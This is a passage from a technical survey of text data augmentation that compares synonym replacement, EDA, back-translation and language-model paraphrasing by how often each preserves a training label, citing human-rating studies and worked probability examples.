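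Coulombe's other grammatical rules are riskier. He allows a program to replace a noun with a pronoun, and his own program turned "I took a train yesterday" into "I took it yesterday", which would no longer fit the topic label "travel". He also allows it to remove adjectives, which turns "a dull film" into "a film" and deletes the reviewer's verdict.

An engineer could add exceptions to these rules, as He and colleagues did when they excluded loops containing "continue". For instance, a program could leave sentences with words like "everyone" and "at least" in the active voice. But the definition of a programming language specifies what every command does, so an engineer can go through the cases and argue that none is missing. English has no such definition, so people find exceptions by thinking of sentences and judging what they mean.

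### Knowledge of cameras and light

A rival explanation is that image transformations work because people understand how photographs are made. Tilting a camera rotates the picture, turning it slightly shifts the picture, moving closer enlarges the subject, and a longer exposure brightens the picture. An engineer can therefore predict how the same object would look in another photograph without taking one. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton justified the colour shifts in their ImageNet network similarly, by noting that an object's identity does not depend on the colour or intensity of the light.

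This explanation accounts for programs and molecules better than discreteness does. People wrote the rules of Java and SMILES, and those rules determine which strings are equivalent. Nobody has a comparable theory of which English sentences mean the same thing.

Linguists do have partial theories of meaning. Formal semantics, which Richard Montague developed around 1970, translates sentences into logic and explains why Chomsky's two sentences differ. But it mostly takes the meanings of individual words as given. It can show that "everyone" and "at least two" interact, but not whether "lamentable" is a fair substitute for "sad" in a film review.

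Numerical data without a theory of this kind have the same problem as text. Blood test results, for example, are numbers that can vary smoothly. Adding 1.5 to a sodium level of 140 leaves it normal, but adding 1.5 to a potassium level of 4.5 makes it dangerously high. An engineer who knew nothing about medicine could not tell which change was safe.

Knowing how cameras work can help identify which pictures could show the same object, but not which label a picture should have. It is not enough to determine that an upside-down 6 is a 9, or that close crops of cars are risky in a dataset with a "wheel" class.

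Discreteness still matters because, without a theory of what determines a text's label, we can't fall back on making very small changes. An engineer with no medical knowledge could add 0.01 to every number in a blood test and be fairly sure that the diagnosis still held, although such a small change would add little to a model's training. The smallest possible change to a sentence is one character, which can be enough to reverse its meaning, as when "now" becomes "not".

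## How well do synonym replacement and other word edits keep the label?

Even a one-letter edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a program that edits words needs a way to guess which changes will keep the label. Programs have used thesauruses, distances between word embeddings, and language models that predict which words fit a gap. Easy Data Augmentation makes only a few random edits. Human readers have judged many of the replacements that these programs make to be poor, although most of the judgements concern replacements that a program selected to mislead a classifier.

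### Synonyms from a thesaurus

In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun took synonyms from the thesaurus of LibreOffice, a free office program, which is based on WordNet. For each text, their program drew a random number r of words to replace. For each of those words, it drew a second random number s, the position of the replacement in the word's list of synonyms. The probabilities were

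P(r) ∝ pʳ and P(s) ∝ qˢ, with p = q = 0.5.

Replacing two words is half as likely as replacing one, and choosing the second synonym on a list is half as likely as choosing the first. Raising p replaces more words, and raising q selects synonyms from further down the list.

The thesaurus ranks synonyms by how close they are to the word's most common meaning, so the program favours that meaning regardless of context. This is better than choosing at random, but the most common meaning was correct for only 61.6% of the ambiguous words in Philippov and colleagues' test.

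Some programs still choose synonyms at random. One described in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) uses WordNet to make three altered copies of each condescending text in its training data. It turned "traumatised refugees" into "shock refugees". WordNet lists "shock" as a synonym of the verb "traumatise", so the sense was suitable but the ending was wrong. Even "shocked refugees" is milder than the original, and the pity in "traumatised" may have helped make the text condescending.

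### Neighbours in an embedding space

In 2015, William Yang Wang and Diyi Yang replaced words in tweets with their nearest neighbours among word embeddings, which are not limited to listed synonyms. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The program multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.

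Antonyms often have similar embeddings. Suppose that, in a small collection of texts, "good" occurs 8 times near "film", 5 times near "acting" and once near "engine". The counts for "bad" are 7, 6 and 1, and for the rarer word "superb" they are 3, 1 and 0. Treating these counts as embeddings gives a cosine of 0.99 between "good" and "bad" and 0.97 between "good" and "superb". The antonym is closer than the synonym because people discuss good and bad films in much the same words. Real embeddings come from a more elaborate calculation on the same kind of evidence.

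*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) describes how to repair trained word embeddings by using lists of known synonyms and antonyms to move synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. This takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

Counter-fitting removes antonyms from a word's nearest neighbours, but the neighbours it leaves are mostly not synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words from news articles after counter-fitting. On average, these included no antonyms, but only 0.22 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense. Another 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. This helps to explain Pluščec and Šnajder's example of replacement by embeddings, in which "Being late is terrible" became "Be behind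 are bad". Two of the four changes, "being" to "be" and "is" to "are", only alter the form of a word.

The remaining 27 neighbours were in none of these groups. Chiang and Lee consider most of them unrelated words but did not ask people to rate them. Some were probably suitable, since WordNet leaves out good replacements, such as "sign" for "evidence" in the sentence about the jury.

### Words predicted from the context

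Kobayashi removed a word from a sentence and had a language model estimate which words could fill the gap. One part of the model read the words before the gap from left to right, another read the words after it from right to left, and the model combined the two. For a sentence S with the word wᵢ removed, this gives a probability p(w | S without wᵢ) for every word w in the vocabulary. The program then draws a replacement at random from an adjusted version of these probabilities:

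p_τ(w) ∝ p(w | S without wᵢ)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ sets the strength of the augmentation. If "good" has a probability of 0.4 and "odd" has 0.1, the program is four times as likely to choose "good" at τ = 1, twice as likely at τ = 2, and sixteen times as likely at τ = 0.5. A very high temperature makes all words almost equally likely, and a temperature near zero almost always gives the most probable word.

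Lowering a language model's sampling temperature does not make word replacement safer in the way that reducing the angle makes an image rotation safer. A lower temperature favours probable words, which can include antonyms, such as "bad" for "fantastic" in "the actors are fantastic".

Kobayashi therefore gave the model the label y as an extra input, so that it estimated p(w | y, S without wᵢ). He trained it first on Wikipedia articles and then on the labelled texts. Its likely replacements for "fantastic" included "funny", "honest" and "entertaining" when the label was "positive", and "tired", "forgettable" and "dull" when it was "negative". The label made little difference to the replacements for "actors", which carries no sentiment.

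Wu, Lv and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation*, did the same with BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT normally adds a list of numbers to each word to mark whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. Wu and colleagues used these numbers to mark the label instead, and trained the model further on labelled texts. Their program then hides one or two words of a training sentence, and the model fills them in.

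Augmentation is most useful when labelled texts are scarce, but a model that is given the label has to learn from those texts which words suit which label. Bayer and colleagues warn that conditional BERT may stop preserving labels in this situation. A poorly trained model might learn only that positive reviews contain positive words. Given "This is not a bad film" with the label "positive", it could then replace "bad" with "great" and make the review negative.

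Predicting a word from its context is different from finding a synonym. Chiang and Lee found that the 30 words ordinary BERT ranked most likely to fill a gap included, on average, 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. Replacing a word with one that isn't a synonym matters less if the label is a topic.

### The four operations of EDA

Wei and Zou designed EDA to work without a language model. For each new copy of a sentence, the program applies one of four operations, chosen at random. The sample outputs below are edited versions of their example sentence, a review of a "superior human comedy" set on the "back roads of life".

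| Operation | Rule | Part of the sample output |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replace n words with random synonyms | "the backward road of life" |
| Random insertion | Insert a synonym of a random word at a random place, n times | "on funniness the back roads of life" |
| Random swap | Exchange the positions of two random words, n times | "on roads back the of life" |
| Random deletion | Delete each word with probability p | "superior human out on the roads of life" |

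Replacement and insertion skip stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". "Funniness" appears in the second sample because WordNet lists it as a synonym of "comedy".

The number of edits depends on the length of the sentence:

n = αl

Here l is the number of words and α is the share of words to change. For deletion, the program sets p = α. Wei and Zou reasoned that a long sentence can take more changes than a short one before its label is in doubt. Their example has 13 words, so α = 0.1 gives n = 1.3, or about one edit. The samples are edited more heavily than this, since the deletion removed three words.

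Wei and Zou recommend α = 0.05 for very small datasets and 0.1 for larger ones. At these settings, most edits leave the words that decide the label unchanged. For a dataset of 500 sentences, they recommend making 16 edited copies of each. About four of the 16 will use deletion, and if a sentence's label depends on the word "not", each of those four has a 1 in 20 chance of losing it. On average, 1.25% of all copies of such sentences lose the word, although about 18% of the sentences will have at least one copy without it. At α = 0.5, 12.5% of the copies would lose it.

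Swapping two words, like deleting one, can change a sentence's label, as when "good, not bad" becomes "bad, not good". Wei and Zou found that classifiers trained on heavily edited sentences did worse, and they think this is because replacing too many words changes what the sentence is.

EDA treats all words as equally important. *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?* (Guo, Han and Huang, 2021) tried to identify the words that indicate a class. It selected words that occurred much more often in that class than in the others and had embeddings close to that of the class name. For "sport", these words included "athletes" and "training". In a sample of Chinese news articles, they made up about 8% of the text, so a single random edit would usually miss them.

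Guo and colleagues saw this as a weakness, because a classifier learns little from edits to unimportant words. Their program deliberately picks words that indicate the class and replaces them with synonyms. This carries little risk for the topic labels they tested, since a poor synonym for "athletes" will probably still suggest sport. In film reviews, the same strategy would concentrate edits on words such as "fantastic", where a bad replacement is most likely to change the label.

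### EDA's evidence that labels survive

Wei and Zou tested whether their edits preserve labels by comparing how a trained network represented original and edited sentences. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, to label statements as "pro" or "con", without using augmentation. They then made nine edited copies of each test sentence, ran the originals and copies through the network, and recorded the numbers in its last layer before the answer. They plotted these in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together. The copies surrounded their originals on the plot, and Wei and Zou concluded that most had kept their labels.

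The plot shows how invariant the network is to the edits, not whether the edits preserve the label. Suppose the network responds to "overheat" but ignores "not". Deleting "not" from "It does not overheat" turns a pro into a con, but the network would represent both sentences almost identically, so the copy would appear beside its original on the plot with the wrong label. BERT made a similar mistake when it classified sentences with swapped words as paraphrases.

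A network can also change its answer when an edit leaves the label unchanged. Guo and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on four classes of Chinese news, and it reached 98.92% accuracy on test articles. But it had learned to associate the word "team" with sport, because "team" was common in the sport articles. Inserting "team" into a sentence about education changed its answer from "education" to "sport". If such a network were used to check whether edits keep the label, it would wrongly reject this one.

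Wei and Zou could have tested their method on sentences that people had edited to reverse the label, like the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected. If those sentences also appeared close to their originals, the plot would be useless for detecting changed labels. The plot therefore adds little support for their conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right for light edits, since the calculation above suggests that few copies lose a crucial word.

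### What readers thought of the replacements

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed people original and altered reviews and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The altered reviews came from two programs that replace words with neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. Reviews from the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers proposed. In one film review, "riveting" became "baffling", and a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

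The edits also damaged the grammar. An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of the texts from one program and 32% from the other. Some were mistakes people almost never make, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

Morris and colleagues attribute the better ratings in earlier studies to the wording of the survey questions. Those studies often asked whether two texts were similar, and a reader may say yes to two long reviews that differ in only a few words, even if those words reverse the reviewer's opinion.

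In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked readers about one replacement at a time. They took 100 replacements from each of four programs, made in news articles and customer reviews, and showed each changed word in an 11-word passage. Readers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, where 5 means "somewhat agree". The researchers also showed a separate set of word pairs without context.

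| Source of the replacement | Average rating without context | Average rating in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| WordNet synonyms | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT's predictions, loose limit on sentence similarity | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BERT's predictions, strict limit on sentence similarity | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

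Readers rated WordNet's synonyms almost as highly as the embedding neighbours when they saw only the two words, but WordNet's ratings fell by more than a point in context. Hauser and colleagues explain that the words are often related, but in a way that doesn't suit the passage. Chiang and Lee found the same problem in 4,140 news articles in which a program had replaced 26,600 words with WordNet synonyms. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the word's sense in the sentence, and 75.4% matched a different sense. For example, "commend" is a fair replacement for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" is a synonym only when "recommend" means pushing for something. Chiang and Lee identified the senses with an automatic tool, so some of these counts are probably wrong.

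### Several replacements in one text

A program usually replaces more than one word, and a single bad replacement can spoil the text. If each replacement preserves the meaning with probability p, independently of the others, then n replacements all preserve it with probability pⁿ. For the best of the four programs, p is 0.24, so two replacements would both preserve the meaning 5.8% of the time, and three would do so 1.4% of the time.

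Hauser and colleagues averaged this over the number of words that each program actually changed:

P(meaning preserved) ≈ Σₙ P(n words changed) × pⁿ

An estimated 4% of the texts altered with embedding neighbours preserved their meaning, because some had only one or two changes. For the weakest program, the estimate was about 1%.

The estimate assumes that word replacements are independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit does not hold. They think the true figures are even worse, because a reader who sees several odd words is less likely to accept the text. But the estimate could also be too pessimistic, because good replacements may cluster in texts whose words have good substitutes. In the extreme case, where 24% of texts contained only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, 24% would keep their meaning however many words changed.

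These ratings also concern meaning, which is a stricter standard than the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) measured the label directly in *Double Perturbation*. They took sentences from film reviews, replaced one word in each with a synonym from a counter-fitted list, and asked three people to judge the sentiment of each version. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences. They then tested sentences in which a language model had already changed a word or two, for instance by turning a "production of grease" into a "production of musicals". The same substitution kept the sentiment in 71% of these cases.

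Even 85% is low for a single replacement. If each of three replacements independently kept the label at that rate, only about 61% of the sentences would keep their label. But some of the disagreement may come from the readers, because people do not always give the same sentence the same label twice.

### Would random replacements do better?

All of these programs chose replacements that made a classifier change its answer. A classifier is more likely to do that when the replacement has altered the correct label, so the samples probably contain more label-altering replacements than a program choosing at random would produce. The ratings therefore don't measure how often ordinary synonym replacement keeps the label.

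There is some evidence that random replacements would also be poor. In "They back the government", a synonym chosen at random from WordNet would match the right sense 17% of the time for "back" and 25% for "government", compared with the 20.2% that Chiang and Lee measured. Two words are a small sample, but they suggest that ignoring the sense could account for most of the mismatches, without any selection.

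Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021), in *Swords*, collected human ratings of word substitutes without using a classifier. They took 1,132 words, each in a short passage, and gathered candidate substitutes from a thesaurus and from an earlier project in which people had suggested words from memory. Up to ten people judged each candidate. Each word had an average of 60.7 candidates. More than half of the judges accepted 4.1 of these, or about 7%, and every judge rejected 39.3. For "straightforward" in "her straightforward honesty", 80% of judges accepted "sincere" and 10% accepted "level".

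This standard was stricter than preserving the meaning, because Lee and colleagues asked judges whether they would consider using the word if they had written the sentence. Even among the substitutes that people had suggested from memory, under instructions not to change the meaning, 75.7% failed to get approval from more than half the judges. Four people had suggested replacing "man" with "kid" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", but no judge would have used it. The share of thesaurus words that keep the meaning, or only the label, must be higher than 7%, but the study doesn't show how much higher.

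More recent evidence is limited. Tran's 2026 comparison did not select edits to mislead a classifier, but its 74% rate of preserved meaning covers typing errors and dropped words as well as synonyms. In *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025), people chose between substitutes from several methods, and no method won a clear majority. The paper argues that a good substitute need not be a synonym, as long as it suits the context. This is close to what augmentation needs, but the survey measured people's preferences, not whether the substitutes preserved a label.

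### Automatic similarity scores

Because people can't read every altered sentence, programs often check them with a similarity score. One kind of score compares the embeddings of the old and new words. Another uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and compares the lists for the original and altered sentences. The program keeps an edit only if the cosine similarity is above a set threshold.

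Hauser and colleagues found that readers were more likely to accept a replacement when either its word or its sentence similarity score was higher. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum scores to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. These changes raised readers' average rating of altered film reviews from 3.41 to 4.06 out of 5 in one collection, and from 3.37 to 4.18 in another. But strict limits also discard good edits, because Hauser and colleagues found that readers accepted many replacements with lower scores.

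Similarity scores are much worse at separating a good replacement from a plausible but wrong one. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news articles with different kinds of words and measured sentence similarity each time. Antonyms scored about as highly as synonyms in the right sense. Even random common words generally left the similarity above 0.8, while programs often set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower. The scores stay high because the two sentences share most of their words, and few sentence encoders learn to tell such sentences apart.

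Word similarity misses different errors. Chiang and Lee tested how well it distinguishes synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With counter-fitted embeddings, it scored 0.980 when the other replacements were antonyms but only 0.627 when they were synonyms in the wrong sense. These embeddings represent a word with the same list of numbers in every sentence, so "urge" is equally close to "recommend" in a film review and in travel advice.

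The score against other forms of the same word was 0.433, worse than guessing. "Recommends" is closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is, so a stricter limit favours replacements that break the grammar. A grammar checker catches only some of these errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found only 0.97 errors per text. They advise researchers to have people read a sample of the altered texts, and to test any automatic filter on deliberately damaged sentences first.

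## How well do back-translation and machine rewriting keep the label?

A program that replaces one word has to find a word that fits the unchanged rest of the sentence. Rewriting the whole sentence avoids this difficulty because the program chooses all the words together. Engineers usually do this by translating the text into another language and back, or by instructing a large language model to reword it.

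### Origins in machine translation

Back-translation began as a way to make training data for translation systems, which learn from pairs such as an English sentence and its German translation. Such pairs are scarce, so researchers used back-translation to make more of them from text in a single language, which is plentiful. According to *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), they first did this between 2009 and 2011, and the technique later proved much more effective with neural networks.

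In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) set out to improve an English-to-German translation system. They first trained a German-to-English system on their existing sentence pairs, then used it to translate 3.6 million German sentences into English, which took about a week on one GPU. They added the resulting pairs to 4.2 million pairs made by human translators.

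In this task, the input is the English sentence and the label is the German sentence that the system should produce. Because people wrote the German labels, the system still learns to produce natural German even when the machine-written English inputs are clumsy.

This lets the method work even with poor translations. Sennrich and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. Their English-to-German system scored 23.6 without the extra pairs. Adding pairs from a weak German-to-English system, which scored 22.3, raised this to 26.0. Pairs from a much better German-to-English system, which scored 28.3, raised it only to 26.6.

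Errors in synthetic text are a bigger risk when training a classifier than when training a translation model. A German sentence still mostly matches its synthetic English translation if one word is wrong, but a single wrong word in a synthetic film review can make its label wrong.

### A round trip through French

Back-translation rewords an English text by translating it into another language and then back into English. Suppose the training data include the review "The film is seldom dull, and the ending is a delight", labeled "positive".

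1. An English-to-French system produces "Le film est rarement ennuyeux, et la fin est un régal".
2. A French-to-English system turns this into "The movie is rarely boring, and the ending is a treat".
3. The program copies the label "positive" to the new sentence and adds the pair to the training data.

Four words have changed, but the label is still correct. The French sentence carries the meaning but not the original English words, so the second system has to choose English words itself. It bases that choice on the whole French sentence, which a gap-filling program cannot do. Kobayashi's language model produced "terrible" as a replacement for "fantastic" because both words fit the gap, but a French word for "fantastic" makes "terrible" a very unlikely translation.

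The French sentence still leaves some choice. "Ennuyeux" can mean "annoying" as well as "boring", and "The movie is rarely annoying" is much fainter praise. Write x for the original, z for a French translation and x′ for the new English sentence. The probability of x′ is

P(x′ | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(x′ | z),

where the sum covers every possible French sentence z. An error in either translation passes into x′, and the program copies the label regardless.

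### Finding the answer again

Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018), in *QANet*, used back-translation to enlarge a question-answering dataset. Each example has a paragraph, a question and an answer that is a stretch of the paragraph. They used one system to produce the five best French translations of each English sentence, and another to produce the five best English translations of each of those, which gave 25 paraphrases per sentence. They built each new paragraph by choosing one paraphrase of every sentence at random, and left the question alone to avoid changing its meaning by accident.

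A paraphrased paragraph may not contain the original answer. In one example, all the departments of a college offer PhD programmes "except for the Department of Pre-Professional Studies", and that department's name is the answer. The paraphrase calls it the "Department of Preparatory Studies". The program searches the new sentence for the words that share the most two-letter sequences with the first and last words of the original answer. It found "Department" and "Studies", and marked the phrase from one to the other as the new answer. The match would probably still have worked if the paraphrase had used "Study", which shares "st", "tu" and "ud" with "Studies". If no candidate scores above a threshold, the program discards the paraphrase.

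The search locates the answer in the new paragraph but does not check whether it is still true. Pre-professional studies usually prepare students for careers such as medicine or law, while "preparatory studies" suggests courses taken before university. The new answer therefore matches the new paragraph but is wrong about the college. This does little harm to a model that only has to find answers in a text. The change is worse when the question mentions "Pre-Professional Studies", because the new paragraph no longer contains that name.

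Classification needs no such search, since one label covers the whole text. Shleifer used back-translation on film reviews in 2019, and Longpre and colleagues later tested it on five classification tasks. They call it task-agnostic, meaning "not tailored to any particular task". Whether back-translation keeps the label still depends on the task, as with any other edit.

### Faithful or varied output

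A translation system gives each possible next word a probability, and the engineer decides how to use these probabilities. Suppose a system translating "ennuyeux" gives "boring" a probability of 0.7, "dull" 0.2 and "annoying" 0.1.

Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step and outputs the best complete one. It would nearly always produce "boring", so repeated runs would give the same sentence. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, and would produce "annoying" 10% of the time. Restricted sampling draws only from the k most probable words. With k = 2, it would produce "boring" 78% of the time and "dull" 22%, and never "annoying". "Dull" keeps the label but repeats the word in the original review.

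In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) compared these methods for training an English-to-German system. They started with 5.2 million human-made pairs and added 24 million German sentences with machine-made English versions. They also tried damaging beam search output by deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler and moving words by up to three places. Perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily, measured how predictable the English was. English written by people had a perplexity of 75.

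| How the program chose the English words | Perplexity of the English | BLEU of the final system |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 72 | 31.78 |
| Sampling from the ten most likely words | 87 | 32.94 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 500 | 33.51 |
| Beam search, then random damage | 2,824 | 33.43 |

Without any synthetic pairs, the system scored 31.00. The two methods that produced the least natural English helped most. Edunov and colleagues suggest that beam search produces sentences that are too regular, so the final system learns little from them.

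The sampled sentences were also less accurate. One German sentence says that conflicting ideas of fairness underlie more than just the political debate. Sampling began the English version with "Mr President", which has no counterpart in the German. Beam search did not add this phrase, but both methods reversed the relation, so that the ideas rested on the debate. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives an example in which unrestricted sampling added a second sentence unrelated to the original. Restricted sampling translated the same sentence accurately, with some variation in wording.

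Classifiers may not benefit from wild rewording as translation systems do. A translation system can learn to ignore a stray "Mr President", because the German sentence it has to produce is genuine and matches the rest of the input. If the program drops "not" from a review, a sentiment classifier has no such second text to correct the error. Edunov and colleagues also found that the advantage of sampling reversed when they had only 80,000 human-made pairs. Their German-to-English system was then so poor that the added noise from sampling did more harm than good.

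Another way to get variety is to generate several candidates and keep the one that differs most from the original, but this also selects for errors. Suppose each of six candidates independently has a 5% chance of changing the label. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If a candidate with a changed label always differs most from the original, the error rate rises from 5% to 26%. The real increase is probably smaller, since many harmless paraphrases also differ a lot from the original.

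### A mean similarity of 0.9999

Back-translation can also be so faithful that it changes almost nothing. Mayaleh and Mayaleh (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning*, translated 5,000 film reviews into French and back with MarianMT, a family of freely available translation models. Using a sentence encoder and the cosine measure described earlier, they found a mean similarity of 0.9999 between each review and its new version. The mean was 0.944 for the random edits of EDA and 0.950 for replacement words chosen by a language model.

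The mean cosine similarity of 0.9999 measures how close the encoder placed the two texts. It does not directly measure whether the label was kept, but it does show how little the texts can have changed. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and a mean that rounds to 0.9999 is at most 0.00015 below that, so the 5,000 reviews together fall short of perfect similarity by at most 0.75. An average EDA copy falls short by 0.056, so at most 13 back-translated reviews can fall that far short, and at most 75 can have a similarity below 0.99. Both back-translations that Mayaleh and Mayaleh print are word-for-word copies of the originals.

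Copies keep their labels, so the safety here was probably close to 1, but the model gains almost no new wording from them. Mayaleh and Mayaleh acknowledge that the method effectively duplicated their data, and attribute this to conservative translation models. Ordinary translation seems unlikely to reproduce thousands of informal reviews exactly. A program fault, such as returning the original text whenever a translation failed, seems at least as plausible an explanation.

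### Instructing a language model to keep the meaning

A large language model needs no second language. The engineer writes an instruction such as "Paraphrase this sentence without changing its meaning" and sends it with each text. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Large Language Models for Textual Data Augmentation*, write this as

x′ = LLM(I, x), y′ = y,

where I is the instruction, x the original text and y its label. The second equation is an assumption. The program copies y whatever the model has written.

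Li and colleagues argue that one instruction does not suit every task. For example, replacing names with pronouns turns "Weber loved the film" into "She loved the film", which is still positive but has lost the only word that a name tagger should mark as a person. They therefore had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, expand 13 handwritten instructions, and ended up with 51. They then trained a smaller model to choose an instruction for each task, favouring those that gave the best results on other tasks, so no step checked whether an individual text had kept its label.

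More detailed instructions do not fully solve the problem either. In *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models*, Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) worked on systems that translate videos of signing into written sentences. They had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each written sentence and told it to preserve the tense, register and content. Some of the paraphrases were still near-copies and others were too free, so they had to filter the output. Some kept the meaning but sounded odd. A German forecast saying that low-pressure areas determine the weather became, in effect, "The determination of our weather is due to low-pressure areas".

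Dal Bianco and colleagues rewrote the labels and kept the inputs, the reverse of what Sennrich and colleagues had done. Even a perfect paraphrase changes the label in this case, because the test compares the output with the wording of a single reference sentence. On a Greek dataset with only 331 different sentences, the score fell from 94.38 to 92.22 BLEU after training with paraphrases. They explain that the system had learned valid wordings that did not match the reference.

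Newer models probably follow such instructions better than GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o. The 2026 tests showed that they are better at identifying the sense of a word in context. But a model can follow an instruction to keep the meaning and still change the style, which can make a style-based label wrong.

### Similarity scores for emotional comments

Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, compared several programs by having them reword Reddit comments that people had labelled with the dataset's five rarest emotions: embarrassment, nervousness, relief, pride and grief. Each translation program back-translated the comments through ten languages. The language models also wrote direct paraphrases.

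To measure change in wording, they compared the set of words A in the original with the set B in the new version:

change = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of words in both sets, and |A ∪ B| is the number in at least one. In the round trip through French, the two reviews share 5 of 13 distinct words, so the change is 1 − 5/13, or about 0.62. They measured whether the meaning survived with the cosine similarity from a sentence encoder.

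| Program and method | Similarity of meaning | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL, a commercial translation service, back-translation | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, back-translation | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5, back-translation | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MarianMT, back-translation | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo, back-translation | 0.15 | 0.96 |

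In the first five rows, similarity falls as the share of new words rises, as expected. MarianMT is an exception. It changed about as many words as the GPT-4 paraphrases but lost much more of the meaning, so much of its variety must have come from bad translation. Models from the same family scored 0.9999 on film reviews. The languages, texts and encoder were different there, but the size of the gap is another reason to doubt the film-review figure.

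GPT-4-turbo's back-translations shared only about 4% of their words with the originals and averaged 21 words instead of 13, which is unlike normal translation. The model may have replied to the comments or elaborated on them, or the program may have paired texts wrongly. In any of these cases, copying the original labels to the new texts would have been unsafe.

Radliński and colleagues did not check whether the labels were still correct, and high similarity would not have guaranteed that they were. "I'm nervous about tomorrow" and "I'm scared about tomorrow" mean nearly the same thing, but the dataset has separate labels for nervousness and fear. A paraphrase that would be harmless in a film review can therefore change which emotion label is correct.

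### Label consistency measured by a language model

Wang and colleagues measured label preservation more directly by having a language model label each altered text and counting how often its label matched the original. They used film reviews with two labels, questions with six labels for the kind of answer required, and requests to a voice assistant with seven labels, such as "PlayMusic".

| Texts | Film reviews | Questions | Voice requests |
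|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered originals | 95.0% | 67.5% | 95.4% |
| EDA's random edits | 92.8% | 61.9% | 91.0% |
| Back-translation | 89.8% | 63.3% | 91.2% |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 93.1% | 67.7% | 94.3% |
| New texts written to fill a gap | 96.6% | 72.8% | 91.6% |

The first row shows that the judge disagreed with the dataset on one in three unaltered questions, possibly because it received label names such as "Entity" and "Description" without definitions. The 63.3% score for back-translated questions therefore does not mean that more than a third of them lost their label.

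For film reviews, we can make a rough correction. Let s be the share of altered reviews that kept their label, and suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on altered and unaltered reviews alike. It then agrees with the original label when the label survived and the judge is right, or when the label changed and the judge is wrong:

agreement = 0.95s + 0.05(1 − s)

For back-translation, an agreement of 0.898 gives s = 0.94, close to the 94.9% of back-translated pairs that human judges accepted as paraphrases in the PAWS project. For both paraphrases and EDA, s is 0.98. For the new texts, s is 1.02, which is impossible, so the judge must have found these texts easier to label than real reviews. Wang and colleagues gave the model the original label and told it to keep that label, so it probably wrote unusually clear examples of each class. These examples are likely to have correct labels,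 but they may not include the hedged and mixed reviews that a classifier will meet in practice.

Each of the ten runs began with only 20 film reviews, so the 95.0% figure is based on about 200 texts and has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. The five-point gap between back-translated and original reviews is probably real, but the two-point gap for paraphrases could be due to chance.

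Back-translation changed "thrill ride" to "alarming ride" in the review "What a concept, what an idea, what a thrill ride", which was labeled "positive". Copying that label to the new text would have taught the classifier that "alarming" is praise. Back-translation also changed "How big is our galaxy in diameter?" to "How great is our galaxy in diameter?", which is awkward English but still a question with a numerical answer.

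Wang and colleagues also measured variety, as the share of three-word sequences that were distinct across the film reviews and their altered copies. The share was 0.69 for back-translation, which used a different intermediate language for each copy, and 0.54 for the paraphrases. Several paraphrases of the same sentence from one model tend to resemble each other. The texts written to fill a gap reached 0.88, but they are new reviews with the same label, not rewordings of the old ones.

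### Hausa and Fongbe

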